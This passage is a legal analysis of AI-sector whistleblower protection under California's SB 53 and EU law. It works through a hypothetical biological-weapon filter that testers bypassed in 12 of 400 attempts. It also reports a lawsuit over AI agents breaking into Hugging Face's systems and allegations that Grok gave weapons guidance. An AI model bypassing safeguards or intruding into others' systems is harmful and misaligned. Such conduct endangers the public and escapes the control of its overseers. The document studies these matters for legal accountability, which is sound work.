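The definition excludes some serious dangers because they are too small or because the harm is spread across separate incidents. A covered employee who expects a model to help someone kill 49 people cannot use the catastrophic-risk provision unless she also expects enough serious injuries to take the total above 50. New York's whistleblower law, by contrast, covers a significant danger to even one person, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The harm must also come from a single incident, so California's definition would not cover the risk of a model helping 30 unconnected poisoners kill two people each, even though 60 people would die.

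The definition also excludes crimes that a human directs, however large, unless they involve one of the listed weapons. If a criminal group used a model to plan and carry out an attack on a power grid, supervising it throughout, the attack would not meet the definition, but it could if the model acted on its own. Cyberattack safeguards are largely meant to stop human attackers, so an OpenAI employee who thought Astra's safeguards too weak against skilled criminals would need to find a breach of the framework or a misleading statement before she could report the problem with protection. Some cases would be hard to classify. For example, a court might or might not find meaningful supervision if a hacker gave an AI agent a target and left it to work overnight.

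SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form, harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it, and lawful activity of the federal government. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Princeton researcher Sophie Luskin (2025) objects to the last exclusion because lawful government activity can still be deadly, citing the atomic bomb tests in Nevada as an example. The exclusion matters in practice because Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all entered partnerships with the Department of Defense in 2025.

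Oddly, the law's limits on what employees may report do not match its definition of who may report. A security engineer may be a covered employee because she is responsible for preventing the theft of model weights. If she believes that the company's defences are poor, she can report the danger only if a theft could lead to one of the listed kinds of catastrophe. A theft that injured a few people would be a critical safety incident, but section 1107.1 does not protect a warning about it beforehand.

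### How the bill became narrower

Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, introduced SB 53 with broader protection than the final law has. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) examined the March 2025 version, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection examined the July version. The table compares both versions with the law Newsom signed.

| | March 2025 | July 2025 | Signed law |
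|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report a danger | Any employee | Employees and contractors, with protection for outside firms that assess catastrophic risk | Covered employees |
| Harm to people | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than 50 killed or seriously injured |
| Link between the harms | No rule | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
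| Cyberattacks | Any cyberattack | Any that the model conducts or assists | Only those without meaningful human oversight |
| What the employee must believe | The company's activities pose a critical risk | The company's activities pose a catastrophic risk | They pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk |
| False statements | False or misleading statements about managing the risk | Materially false or misleading statements | The same, unless made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances |

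Only the lower casualty threshold widened the protection, and most of the other changes came late. Contractors still had protection on 2 September, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for the Assembly's vote. By 5 September they had lost it, and the bill protected only covered employees who reported a danger. Legislators had about a week to consider the new text before the Assembly passed it on 12 September by 59 votes to 7. The Senate agreed the next day by 29 to 8, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows.

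Some amendments also reduced the number of breaches that employees could report. The July version of the bill required companies to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights to the state as a critical safety incident. The signed law requires this only if the access results in death or injury, so employees have no reporting violation to disclose if a company conceals a theft that caused no such harm. The amendments also dropped the independent compliance audits that would have begun in 2030, which removed the main outside check on the companies while protection for insiders was being reduced.

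The exemption for honest mistakes covers a false statement only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable given what the company knew. An employee can therefore report an unreasonable false statement without suggesting that anyone lied.

The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, tried to find out who had asked for the late changes. Wiener could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had raised concerns about trade secrets and bad publicity. He defended the compromise, saying that if too many people were protected, more of them might use the protection unfairly against the companies.

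Business groups wanted the bill to go no further than existing law. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations argued that it should protect only reports of illegality, because employers and employees can then tell what is covered. They pointed out that researchers often disagree about which experiments are risky, and called the terms "specific and substantial danger" inherently subjective. Researchers do often disagree, but a rule limited to illegality would protect employees who report weak safeguards only if weak safeguards were illegal, and SB 53 sets no minimum standard for safeguards.

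### Which developers SB 53 covers

No public register lists the companies that SB 53 covers. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. That count is best treated as a minimum because it relies on public information about how much computing power companies use. Anthropic was not on the list, but it described itself as one of the developers SB 53 would govern when it wrote to legislators in support of the bill.

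Google and Meta both have annual revenue far above $500 million, so either would be a large frontier developer as soon as it began training a model above the computing threshold. The computing total includes later fine-tuning, which may bring a model above the threshold after its first training run. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its summary *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), expected technological progress to bring many more models into scope. The revenue test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, including that of companies under common ownership, so a developer's status can change every January.

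An employee may not know whether her company has used enough computing power to be covered by SB 53. Frontier developers must notify covered employees of their rights, either by posting a notice or in writing every year, and receiving this notice may be the clearest sign that her employer considers itself covered. SB 53 also protects her only if California law governs her job. The DeepMind researchers in Britain whose contracts forbade them to criticise Google cannot rely on it, even if Google is a frontier developer.

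SB 53 does not cover companies below the computing threshold, even if their models are dangerous. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that such models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and may require further legislation.

### A major extension or an illusion

Supporters and critics of SB 53 disagree partly because they compare it with different laws. Wiener called it "a very bold new step" because it protects reports about safety practices that may be legal. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch say it gives some employees "unprecedented rights" to report catastrophic risks, but criticise the loss of protection for outside evaluators. Koch leads AIWI, so he has no obvious reason to overpraise the law.

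The San Francisco Public Press disputed Wiener's claim of novelty. It found that laws for aviation, railways and vehicle manufacturing already protect workers who report a hazard, whether or not it is illegal, and also cover contractors. California has a similar rule for health care. SB 53 is weaker than those laws and SB 1047, but it goes further than California's general whistleblower law, which protects only reports of illegality.

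A covered employee may report a foreseeable catastrophe before it happens, and any employee may report a breach that has harmed nobody. The Public Press therefore went too far in concluding that employees mostly have protection only after someone has suffered harm. It appears to have confused critical safety incidents, most of which involve harm, with the dangers that an employee may report. Critical safety incidents determine who counts as a covered employee and what the company must report.

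Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that supported an early draft, told the Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to predict enough damage to qualify. Section 1107.1 requires only reasonable grounds, but it is still hard for an employee to judge, before any court has considered her case, whether her evidence supports a belief that there is a risk of more than 50 casualties in a single event. Luskin expects companies to contest each qualification in the definition and thinks that many valid claims will fail. She suggests that employees may do better with California's older common-law claim for dismissals that violate public policy.

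SB 53 most plausibly counts as a major extension of whistleblower protection when employees report breaches of the law, because the protection covers every employee and depends on facts that someone can often check. Critics have the better argument about dangers that break no law, since protection then depends on a difficult prediction and on whether the employee belongs to a job category with uncertain boundaries.

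### Applying SB 53 to the invented case

In the hypothetical case, the developer is large and its staff are in California. Its framework promises safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" the risk of biological weapons, and its tester got past them in 12 of 400 attempts.

In variant C, the company publishes a statement that no attempt succeeded. Any employee who has seen the test log has good grounds to believe that the statement is false, whether she works in safety, sales or accounting. The statement might be true if the company had repaired the filter, run another 400 attempts, all of which failed, and meant to describe those. But an employee who did not know about the second run could still have had reasonable cause to report the statement.

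In variant B, the company skipped a round of testing that its framework promised, and any employee can report that too. The breach is clear if the framework commits the company to a second round before every release, but if it provides for further testing "as appropriate", managers can answer that they considered another round unnecessary. The employee also has to check that the promise appears in the framework the company has designated under SB 53.

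In variant A, the company publishes the 3% and calls it sufficient. If the tester reports this as a breach of the framework, a court may well conclude that a disagreement over the word "sufficiently" does not give her reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. She could instead report a catastrophic danger, but only if she is a covered employee. She almost certainly is, because assessing the risk of a biological attack is her job. The engineer who read the results in passing probably is not. A contractor who ran the same 400 attempts would have no protection in any of the three variants.

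The tester must then connect the 3% to a catastrophe. Biological weapons are on the list, and human misuse of them counts, so her position is much stronger than that of a colleague worried about hackers. But the harmful answers must amount to expert-level help and contain something that people cannot readily find elsewhere. The exclusion for public information would defeat her claim if all 12 answers repeated what a textbook says. Answers that solved problems that usually stop amateurs would be strong initial evidence for it.

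She would also have to consider the company's other protections. Suppose building the weapon takes five separate pieces of help, and a user makes 50 attempts at each, with the 78% chance of success worked out earlier. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of getting all five is 0.78^5, or about 29%. That is still alarming, but it takes 250 attempts, which gives the company's monitoring many more chances to catch the user. The tester's belief is more reasonable if she knows that monitoring missed such users in a trial than if she has never asked how it works. A careful report would therefore discuss the content of the answers and the quality of the monitoring as well as the 3%.

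SB 53 therefore gives much stronger protection to an employee who reports that a company broke a promise than to one who reports that the promise was too weak. If the invented company's framework had promised to keep successful attacks below 1%, any employee could report the 3% as a breach without having to predict a catastrophe. Because the company promised only to "sufficiently reduce" the risk, protection for the same report depends on the tester's job and on her ability to show how people might die. Each developer writes its own framework, so a company that avoids precise commitments also limits how many of its staff the law protects when they challenge its safeguards.

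## Where a California report goes and what protects the person who makes it

To have legal protection, an employee must also take her report to the right person. For the tester in the invented case, that could be a manager or the Attorney General, but not a newspaper.

### Who may receive a report

Under section 1107.1, which SB 53 added, covered employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. Section 1102.5, which lets any employee report a breach of the law, has a longer list of recipients.

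| Recipient | Danger that breaks no law (section 1107.1) | Breach of the law (section 1102.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Yes | Yes |
| Federal authority | Yes | Yes, if it is a government agency |
| Office of Emergency Services, police | No | Yes |
| Manager with authority over the employee | Yes | Yes |
| Colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | Only if also a covered employee | Yes |
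| Public body holding an investigation or hearing | Only if it is a federal authority | Yes |
| Outside evaluator, journalist, the public | No | No |

A covered employee could easily report to the wrong colleague. Suppose the tester believes that her company has created a catastrophic danger without breaking any law, and she tells a company lawyer who has no authority over her. If the lawyer also has no responsibility for safety incidents, section 1107.1 does not protect her for the disclosure. She would be safer telling her own manager, who does have authority over her.

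The Institute for Law & AI points out that the Office of Emergency Services is an odd omission, because companies must send it their incident reports. The office must also give the public a way to report critical safety incidents. It has to review the companies' reports but may ignore those from the public.

SB 53 does not define "federal authority". The institute thinks the term may not include members of Congress, so a covered employee who wants to warn a senator about a danger that breaks no law cannot be sure of protection.

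Neither section protects an employee for taking a concern to an outside evaluator such as METR. Two of the researchers in OpenAI's disputed October dismissals blame their contact with such groups, according to KJZZ. Outside evaluators have no protection of their own either, even if they help the state investigate a developer.

An employee who chooses to report to the Attorney General can call a whistleblower hotline, whose staff refer calls to the appropriate government authority. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may also pass covered employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. That list does not include the employee's confidentiality, but the Attorney General must protect it in his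 yearly summary of such reports.

Covered employees' reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so an employer cannot obtain one through a records request. But the institute notes that no rule guarantees anonymity or confidentiality to someone who reports to the state. An employee can withhold her name, but that makes it harder for investigators to ask her questions.

### The anonymous channel inside the company

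Large frontier developers must run a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

The quarterly rule improves on the voluntary policies, which give employees no direct route to the board. If the tester objected to the 3% and a compliance team closed the matter, the directors would still see her objection and the team's answer. But they might see them too late, because a company that releases a model in January could wait until the end of March to share a report from the week of the release.

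SB 53 does not require a company to share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing, but it does not forbid this either, and the accused person's colleagues on the board still receive the report. The law also does not specify who runs the reporting channel. The institute warns that employees may hesitate to use it if reports go to the company's lawyers or to an executive whom a report might accuse. SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, so a company could send the same "still under review" message every month.

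Developers only have to open the channel to covered employees. The institute believes section 1102.5 would protect any employee who used the channel to report a breach of the law, but it is unsure whether companies will give all employees access.

Restricting access makes it easier to work out who wrote a report. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, 150 of them covered, and only eight people have seen the biological test log. A vague safety complaint could come from any of the 150, or from any of the 3,000 if everyone had access. A report that 12 of 400 attempts succeeded could come only from the eight. If the tester had objected to that figure in a meeting, her managers would have little doubt that she wrote the report. The institute expects that companies will often be able to identify reporters and notes that SB 53 does not explicitly bar them from trying.

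Opening the channel to all staff would protect the tester most when many people know the facts. If the company published a false claim that no attempt had succeeded, and dozens of people had read the real results, she would be one of many possible reporters. Opening the channel would do little for her if her report depended on details that only her team knew.

Anonymity can also weaken a later lawsuit. To win, the employee must connect her dismissal to her report, and the company can reply that it never knew who wrote it. An employee who reports under her own name gives up secrecy but has proof that her employer knew.

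The good-faith test for using the channel is easier to meet than the reasonable-cause test for protection against retaliation. Suppose a security engineer hears at lunch that the biological filter "barely works" and honestly believes it. He can report this through the channel. But if the company identifies and dismisses him, he will probably lose a claim under section 1107.1, because a remark at lunch is weak evidence of a catastrophic risk. Letting employees raise vague worries early is sensible, because that is when they are easiest to check. But employees invited to report such worries will naturally assume that the law also protects them.

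### Notices and contracts

A developer that posts its notice of rights in the workplace must keep it on display at all times, give new staff an equivalent notice, and send it periodically to those who work remotely. A developer can instead send a written notice each year, but must then ensure that each covered employee acknowledges it. Luskin, who otherwise criticises the law's whistleblower provisions, welcomes the duty to post these rights in workplaces.

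The yearly notice may be more useful to an employee than the poster. If a company sends the notice only to covered employees, a signed acknowledgement would help an employee show that her employer considered her covered, which a poster would not.

The California Workplace Law Blog explains that California employers must also display a general whistleblower notice, and that another state law required the Labor Commissioner to write a model. The model describes the older whistleblower laws. If an AI developer displayed only this kind of notice, its safety staff would probably not know that they may report a danger even if it breaks no law.

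SB 53 bans contracts that block protected reports. This builds on an older rule that forbids employers to adopt or enforce rules and policies that prevent staff from reporting illegality to the authorities. The ban should stop a company from using an old confidentiality agreement against a report protected by section 1107.1. Developers also may not enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report under section 1102.5 about any other breach of the law.

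SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, which could matter for military work. If a defence contract forbade staff to share information with state officials, a covered employee might be unable to rely on SB 53 when reporting to the Attorney General, even if she could still report to a federal authority.

### Proving retaliation

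A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue the company herself, but according to the National Law Review, private parties cannot sue over breaches of the Act's other duties. A dismissed tester could therefore ask a court to decide whether the company fired her in retaliation, but not to order it to strengthen its filters.

She must first show that section 1107.1 protected her report, which requires that she was a covered employee, told one of the listed recipients, and had reasonable cause for her belief. She must then show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that retaliation for her report was a contributing factor in her dismissal, though it need not have been the main reason.

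The burden of proof then moves to the company, which must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, for legitimate and independent reasons. In California, this standard requires a high probability. Suppose a jury thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed the tester anyway for missing deadlines. The company would win under the ordinary standard but lose under this one, because 60% falls well short of a high probability.

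The California Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) that the same test applies to claims under section 1102.5. Employees therefore do not have to prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext, as they would under the test federal courts use in many employment cases.

The shift in the burden of proof helps only employees who get past the first stage, and the evidence they need is often in the company's files. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case. Under SB 53, OpenAI would have to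 prove its explanation to a high standard only if she first showed that she had made a protected report and that it had contributed to her dismissal. Child-safety concerns would not normally meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so she would probably have to show that she had reasonable cause to suspect a breach of the law.

An employee can also ask for an injunction, a court order that could put her back in her job while the case continues. The court must issue appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, which is much easier to show than the whole case. It must also consider whether the dismissal will discourage other covered employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order, but the company can still discipline her for unrelated conduct. This may be the most valuable protection in section 1107.1, because lawsuits can take years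 and a safety researcher away from a laboratory that long will know little about its current models.

The institute points out that SB 53 protects the employee but not her relatives, although both partners work in AI in many San Francisco Bay Area couples. A researcher whose husband works for the same company has to consider the risk to his job as well as her own.

### Damages and fines

Section 1107.1 allows a court to award reasonable attorney's fees to an employee who wins, which matters because few people could otherwise afford to fight a large AI company. The section sets no amount for damages, but it preserves remedies under other laws, and the institute expects a successful whistleblower to receive damages. Procom's *Whistleblowers are Protected*, a summary of the rules for employers, lists reinstatement, back pay and lost benefits among the possible remedies.

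The state's fines are much smaller. The Labor Commissioner can impose up to $10,000 for each violation of the general whistleblower statute, and the institute treats this as the maximum for violating SB 53's whistleblower provisions too. The penalty of up to $1 million for large developers that break SB 53's other rules does not apply to retaliation or to failure to set up the anonymous channel. The $1 million maximum was $10 million in an earlier version of the bill, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

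Even a company at the $500 million annual revenue threshold for large developers takes in $10,000 in about ten and a half minutes and $1 million in about seventeen and a half hours. The institute concludes that a $10,000 fine will not deter retaliation.

Damages could be a stronger deterrent than the fine because AI researchers can lose so much. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity, nearly 200 times the maximum fine. A company that dismissed someone with that much unvested equity might have to pay for her loss and her legal fees. But it would pay only if she sued and won, and the damages would not change the decision she objected to. A company might accept that cost to keep a profitable release on schedule.

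### Lawsuits and complaints in 2026

No lawsuit under section 1107.1 appears to have become public in 2026. The closest case is that of Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who sued the company and its owner, SpaceX, on 9 June, according to Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026). xAI had dismissed him on 15 September 2025, two weeks before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, so he sued under section 1102.5 and other older laws.

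Kim's lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which gives only his side. Kim alleges that from December 2024 he repeatedly complained that xAI was neglecting the safety of its chatbot, Grok. He says he warned that Grok could give people usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons, and proposed stronger biological-risk tests and training the model to refuse dangerous questions. He also says he sent the legal department a report he wrote on racial bias in Grok. According to the complaint, his supervisor, a co-founder of xAI, called AI safety "useless" and dismissed him the week he was due to demonstrate his findings, then repeatedly changed the reason.

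Section 1102.5 requires Kim to connect these warnings to breaches of the law. His lawyers cite a federal ban on distributing information about weapons, state consumer-protection law, and a state policy on the responsible use of AI. The federal ban is hard to apply here because it covers information given to people the company knows intend violence. Like the OpenAI employees who went to the SEC in 2024, Kim has had to describe a safety problem as a different kind of offence.

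If xAI had dismissed him a year later, he could have relied on SB 53 for the warnings about biological weapons. His full-time move to the safety team would probably have made him a covered employee, and his supervisor would have been a valid recipient for them. He would still have needed evidence that Grok posed a risk of mass casualties. He would have needed another law for the report on racial bias, since bias does not count as a catastrophic risk.

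Kim is seeking compensation for lost pay and emotional distress, punitive damages, and his legal fees. He also alleges that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his equity from vesting.

Outsiders have made the best-known allegations that a company broke SB 53. In February, a watchdog organisation claimed that OpenAI had violated the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). In September, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control, according to Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026). Outsiders can notice that a document is missing without an employee's help, but would find it much harder to discover that a published test result is false.

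On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair-competition and public-nuisance law but not SB 53. Bonta's office said OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions about such incidents, and it asked anyone with relevant information to come forward through the office's website, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI employees who respond can rely on section 1102.5 if they have reasonable cause to believe their information reveals a violation of the law.

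Some employees may already have reported to the Attorney General confidentially. From January 2027, he must give the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the covered employees' reports he has reviewed.

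## Protection for AI employees in the European Union and the United Kingdom

An AI tester in Paris has broader whistleblower protection than one in San Francisco. EU law covers contractors and former staff, requires whoever receives a report to keep the whistleblower's identity confidential, and sometimes protects people who go to the press. But it protects only reports about breaches of EU law. Britain's older law also protects warnings about danger to a single person, even if no one has broken a law.

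The European Union's rules come from *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), often known as the Whistleblower Directive. It required member states to pass national laws that meet a minimum standard by 17 December 2021. Since August 2026, the AI Act has extended these rules to people who report breaches of the Act.

### Who has protection in the EU

The directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, self-employed contractors, board members, shareholders, volunteers, trainees and anyone working for a contractor or supplier. It also protects former staff, and job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. SB 53 does not cover most of these people.

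The directive also requires member states to forbid retaliation against anyone who helps with a report at work, against colleagues and relatives whom an employer could punish, and against companies that the reporter owns or works for. If an employee of an outside testing firm reports a developer and the developer then cancels the firm's contract, the firm could have its own claim, because the directive lists early termination of a contract for services as a form of retaliation.

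Campaign groups do not get the same protection. Koivula and Koch note in their guide for AI insiders that only individuals qualify as helpers under the directive. AIWI would therefore not qualify.

### Which breaches count

The directive applies to breaches of EU law in listed areas such as product safety, consumer protection, public health, data protection and network security. Section 1107.1 in California protects some reports of a danger that breaks no law, and the directive has no equivalent. But the directive defines a breach broadly enough to include technically lawful acts that defeat the purpose of the rules. Employees may also report reasonable suspicions, breaches that are very likely to occur, and attempts to conceal a breach.

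For AI staff, most of this protection therefore depends on what the AI Act requires. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*. Systemic risks are roughly those that could cause large-scale harm across society. Because the Act requires companies to mitigate these risks, a weak safeguard may break the law even if the company has kept every promise in its framework. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that a model has inadequate cybersecurity protection.

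The Act is less helpful before release. It does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market, according to the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory. Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether an employee could report risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. But if the company has set a release date, the employee can argue that a breach is very likely to occur.

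To qualify for protection, she needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and falls within the directive's scope, and she must use one of the permitted routes. If the 12 harmful answers in the invented case came from a filter that the company had already replaced without telling the tester, her report would be mistaken, but she could still be protected. Motive is not one of the conditions, so a grudge against a manager would not disqualify her. Member states must penalise people who knowingly report false information.

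### Article 87 and the 2026 Omnibus

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, is a single sentence that applies the directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the protection of the people who make them. It took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application.

The EU amended the Act just before that date through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The Omnibus left Article 87 unchanged (Council of the EU, 2026). It postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems, such as certain biometric tools, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, but did not postpone those for general-purpose models. A tester at a frontier developer can therefore already use Article 87, while staff at a company that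 sells only high-risk systems will have fewer breaches to report until the postponed duties apply.

Before August 2026, AI staff had to connect their concerns to an area the directive already covered. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Commission thought protection would not automatically apply to reports about the AI Act. Koivula and Koch suggested relying on product safety, consumer protection or data protection law. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) went further, arguing that the AI Act is itself a product safety law and that the directive therefore covered it from the start. This is plausible, but an employee relying on it would have had to persuade a court.

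The date of the report may still matter for someone who reported in July 2026 and lost her job in September. The Commission's launch statement, quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, suggests that protection covers only reports made from 2 August onwards.

### Internal and external channels

An employee may go directly to an authority without first reporting inside the company. Member states must still encourage internal reporting first where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the employee believes there is no risk of retaliation.

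Companies with at least 50 workers must set up an internal channel for reports and appoint an impartial person or department to follow up on them. They may choose whether to open the channel to contractors and former staff. A contractor without access can still report to an authority.

| | Company channel | National authority | AI Office tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation of receipt | 7 days | 7 days | 7 working days |
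| Feedback | 3 months | 3 months, or 6 in justified cases | 3 months, or 6 in exceptional cases |
| Anonymous reports | National law decides whether the company must accept them | National law decides whether the authority must accept them | Accepted |

These deadlines go further than SB 53, which requires monthly updates but does not require the company to report a result. Under the directive, feedback must explain what action the company or authority has taken or plans to take, and why. An authority must also tell the employee the final outcome of any investigation.

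Whoever handles a report may not reveal the reporter's identity, or any detail that would let others work it out, to anyone but authorised staff without the reporter's explicit consent. The exception is when the law requires disclosure for an official investigation or court case. Few people had seen the tester's log, so the person handling her report might be unable to mention the log's figures to her managers. This protects her better than California's anonymous channel does, but it could also make the report harder to investigate. If she reported anonymously and was later identified, she would still be protected against retaliation.

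### When an employee may go to the press

Article 15 protects an employee who discloses information publicly in any of these situations:

- She has reported to an authority, either directly or after reporting internally, and nobody has taken appropriate action within the deadline.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for example because of a risk of irreversible damage.
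- She has reasonable grounds to believe that an authority would expose her to retaliation or is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, for example because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the company.

Koivula and Koch describe an unanswered internal report as enough, but Article 15 also requires a report to an authority unless one of the other grounds applies. Waiting for the authority's deadline to pass would often take too long for an AI release. If the tester went to an authority two weeks before her company released a model, the model would be available for about eleven weeks before the usual three-month deadline passed.

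The danger ground is more useful to the tester because an engineered disease could cause irreversible damage, and she would need reasonable grounds to believe only that the breach "may" pose such a danger. Her employer could reply that its monitoring makes an attack unlikely and that nothing is imminent. She might also argue that the authority lacks the expertise to act, but the directive's examples concern collusion and lost evidence, so a court might not accept the authority's inexperience as a reason to bypass it.

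Even with these conditions, the right goes further than campaigners expect American legislators to go. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide to drafting such laws, Ganz and Koch (2026) acknowledge that international best practice protects some public disclosures, but they do not recommend such protection for the United States because it would be unprecedented there.

### Retaliation and contracts

The directive reverses the burden of proof. Suppose the tester reports a breach on 1 March and her employer dismisses her on 1 April. In California she would have to show that the report probably contributed to her dismissal. Under the directive she has to show only that she made the report and suffered harm. The court must then presume retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". Ganz and Koch recommend a narrower presumption for American laws, covering punishment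 within 90 days of a report.

The directive does not specify how strong the employer's proof must be, so a national court could accept weaker evidence than the "clear and convincing" proof California requires. The presumption still helps the employee most at the beginning of a case, when the company holds most of the evidence.

Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, poor performance reviews, reputational harm on social media and industry-wide blacklisting. Member states must provide whistleblowers with full compensation and access to interim measures while a case continues. They must also penalise companies that retaliate, obstruct a report or bring vexatious lawsuits against the whistleblower, but the directive sets no minimum fine.

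Article 24 prevents any agreement, policy or condition of employment from waiving or limiting these rights, and it expressly covers agreements to arbitrate future disputes. In the EU, a clause like the one Meta used against Sarah Wynn-Williams could not stop an employee from making a protected report, though it might still restrict criticism that reveals no breach.

A person who meets the directive's conditions is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or disclosing a trade secret if she has reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach. The tester could probably hand over her test log but would struggle to justify copying the model's weights. She would still be liable for any separate crime she committed to obtain the information, such as hacking into a colleague's account. The directive does not override national rules on classified information,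 which could limit reports about models adapted for military use.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, launched the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* in November 2025 for people with a professional connection to a model provider. They can submit a report in any EU language, attach documents, and use a secure inbox to answer questions and follow the report's progress, all without giving their name. The Office promises to say within fourteen working days whether it has the power to handle a case, according to eucrim.

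According to AIWI, three staff members receive all the reports and need the reporter's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI called the tool the world's first whistleblowing channel dedicated to AI professionals. It had helped shape the tool by commenting on drafts of its policies, and it acknowledged that it could not verify the protections in practice.

Insiders can also use a reporting channel that ordinary citizens cannot. According to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, the separate tool for the public does not accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties for general-purpose models. Companies that build products on these models have their own channel. The tester could use the whistleblower tool, but a biologist who read about the 3% failure rate in the newspaper could use neither the public tool nor the companies'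 channel.

The tool accepts reports about any activity that could endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust, but the directive protects only people who report breaches of EU law. An employee could therefore report a legitimate concern and later discover that she had no protection against dismissal. Article 6 of the directive gives people who report a breach to an EU body the same protection, under the same conditions, as those who report to a national authority. Koivula and Koch, writing before the tool's launch, had expected reports to national authorities to receive the strongest protection.

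The Commission's page on the tool does not say how many reports it has received or what came of them. Member states that centrally collect figures on reports to national authorities must send them to the Commission each year, but this duty does not cover reports made directly to the AI Office.

### Promises in the Code of Practice

In the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The code's indicators of such a culture include telling staff about the company's whistleblower policy every year, making the policy easy for them to find, acting on internal reports, and not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe.

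This promise covers warnings about risk even if they do not reveal a breach of the law. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed this chapter, the only one xAI accepted. The code allows xAI to keep its whistleblower policy private if staff can easily consult it.

An employee probably could not enforce the promise in court, because the company makes it in a voluntary code rather than in her contract. The Omnibus text published by the Council of the EU describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". If a signatory retaliated against her, she could still report this to the AI Office as evidence that the company was not following the code, or cite it in a claim under national law.

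### National laws and staff in San Francisco

All member states had passed laws to implement the directive by July 2025, but a 2024 Commission report found shortcomings in several of them, including in the range of breaches covered and the protection against retaliation, according to Koivula and Koch. These shortcomings matter because a directive normally binds governments, so an employee who sues a private company has to rely mainly on national law. Article 87 is part of a regulation, which applies directly, and a lawyer could argue that it makes up for any gap in national law. Until courts settle the point, a tester in one country may have a stronger case than a colleague in another.

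The directive's annex lists the EU laws whose breaches employees may report. Legislators added the Digital Markets Act to the annex in 2022, but for the AI Act they relied on Article 87 of the act itself. A country that copied the annex into its own law may therefore have to amend that law to include the AI Act. Koivula and Koch expected some countries to be late. When they wrote their guide, Ireland had not yet chosen an authority to receive reports about AI, although OpenAI oversees its European framework through an Irish subsidiary.

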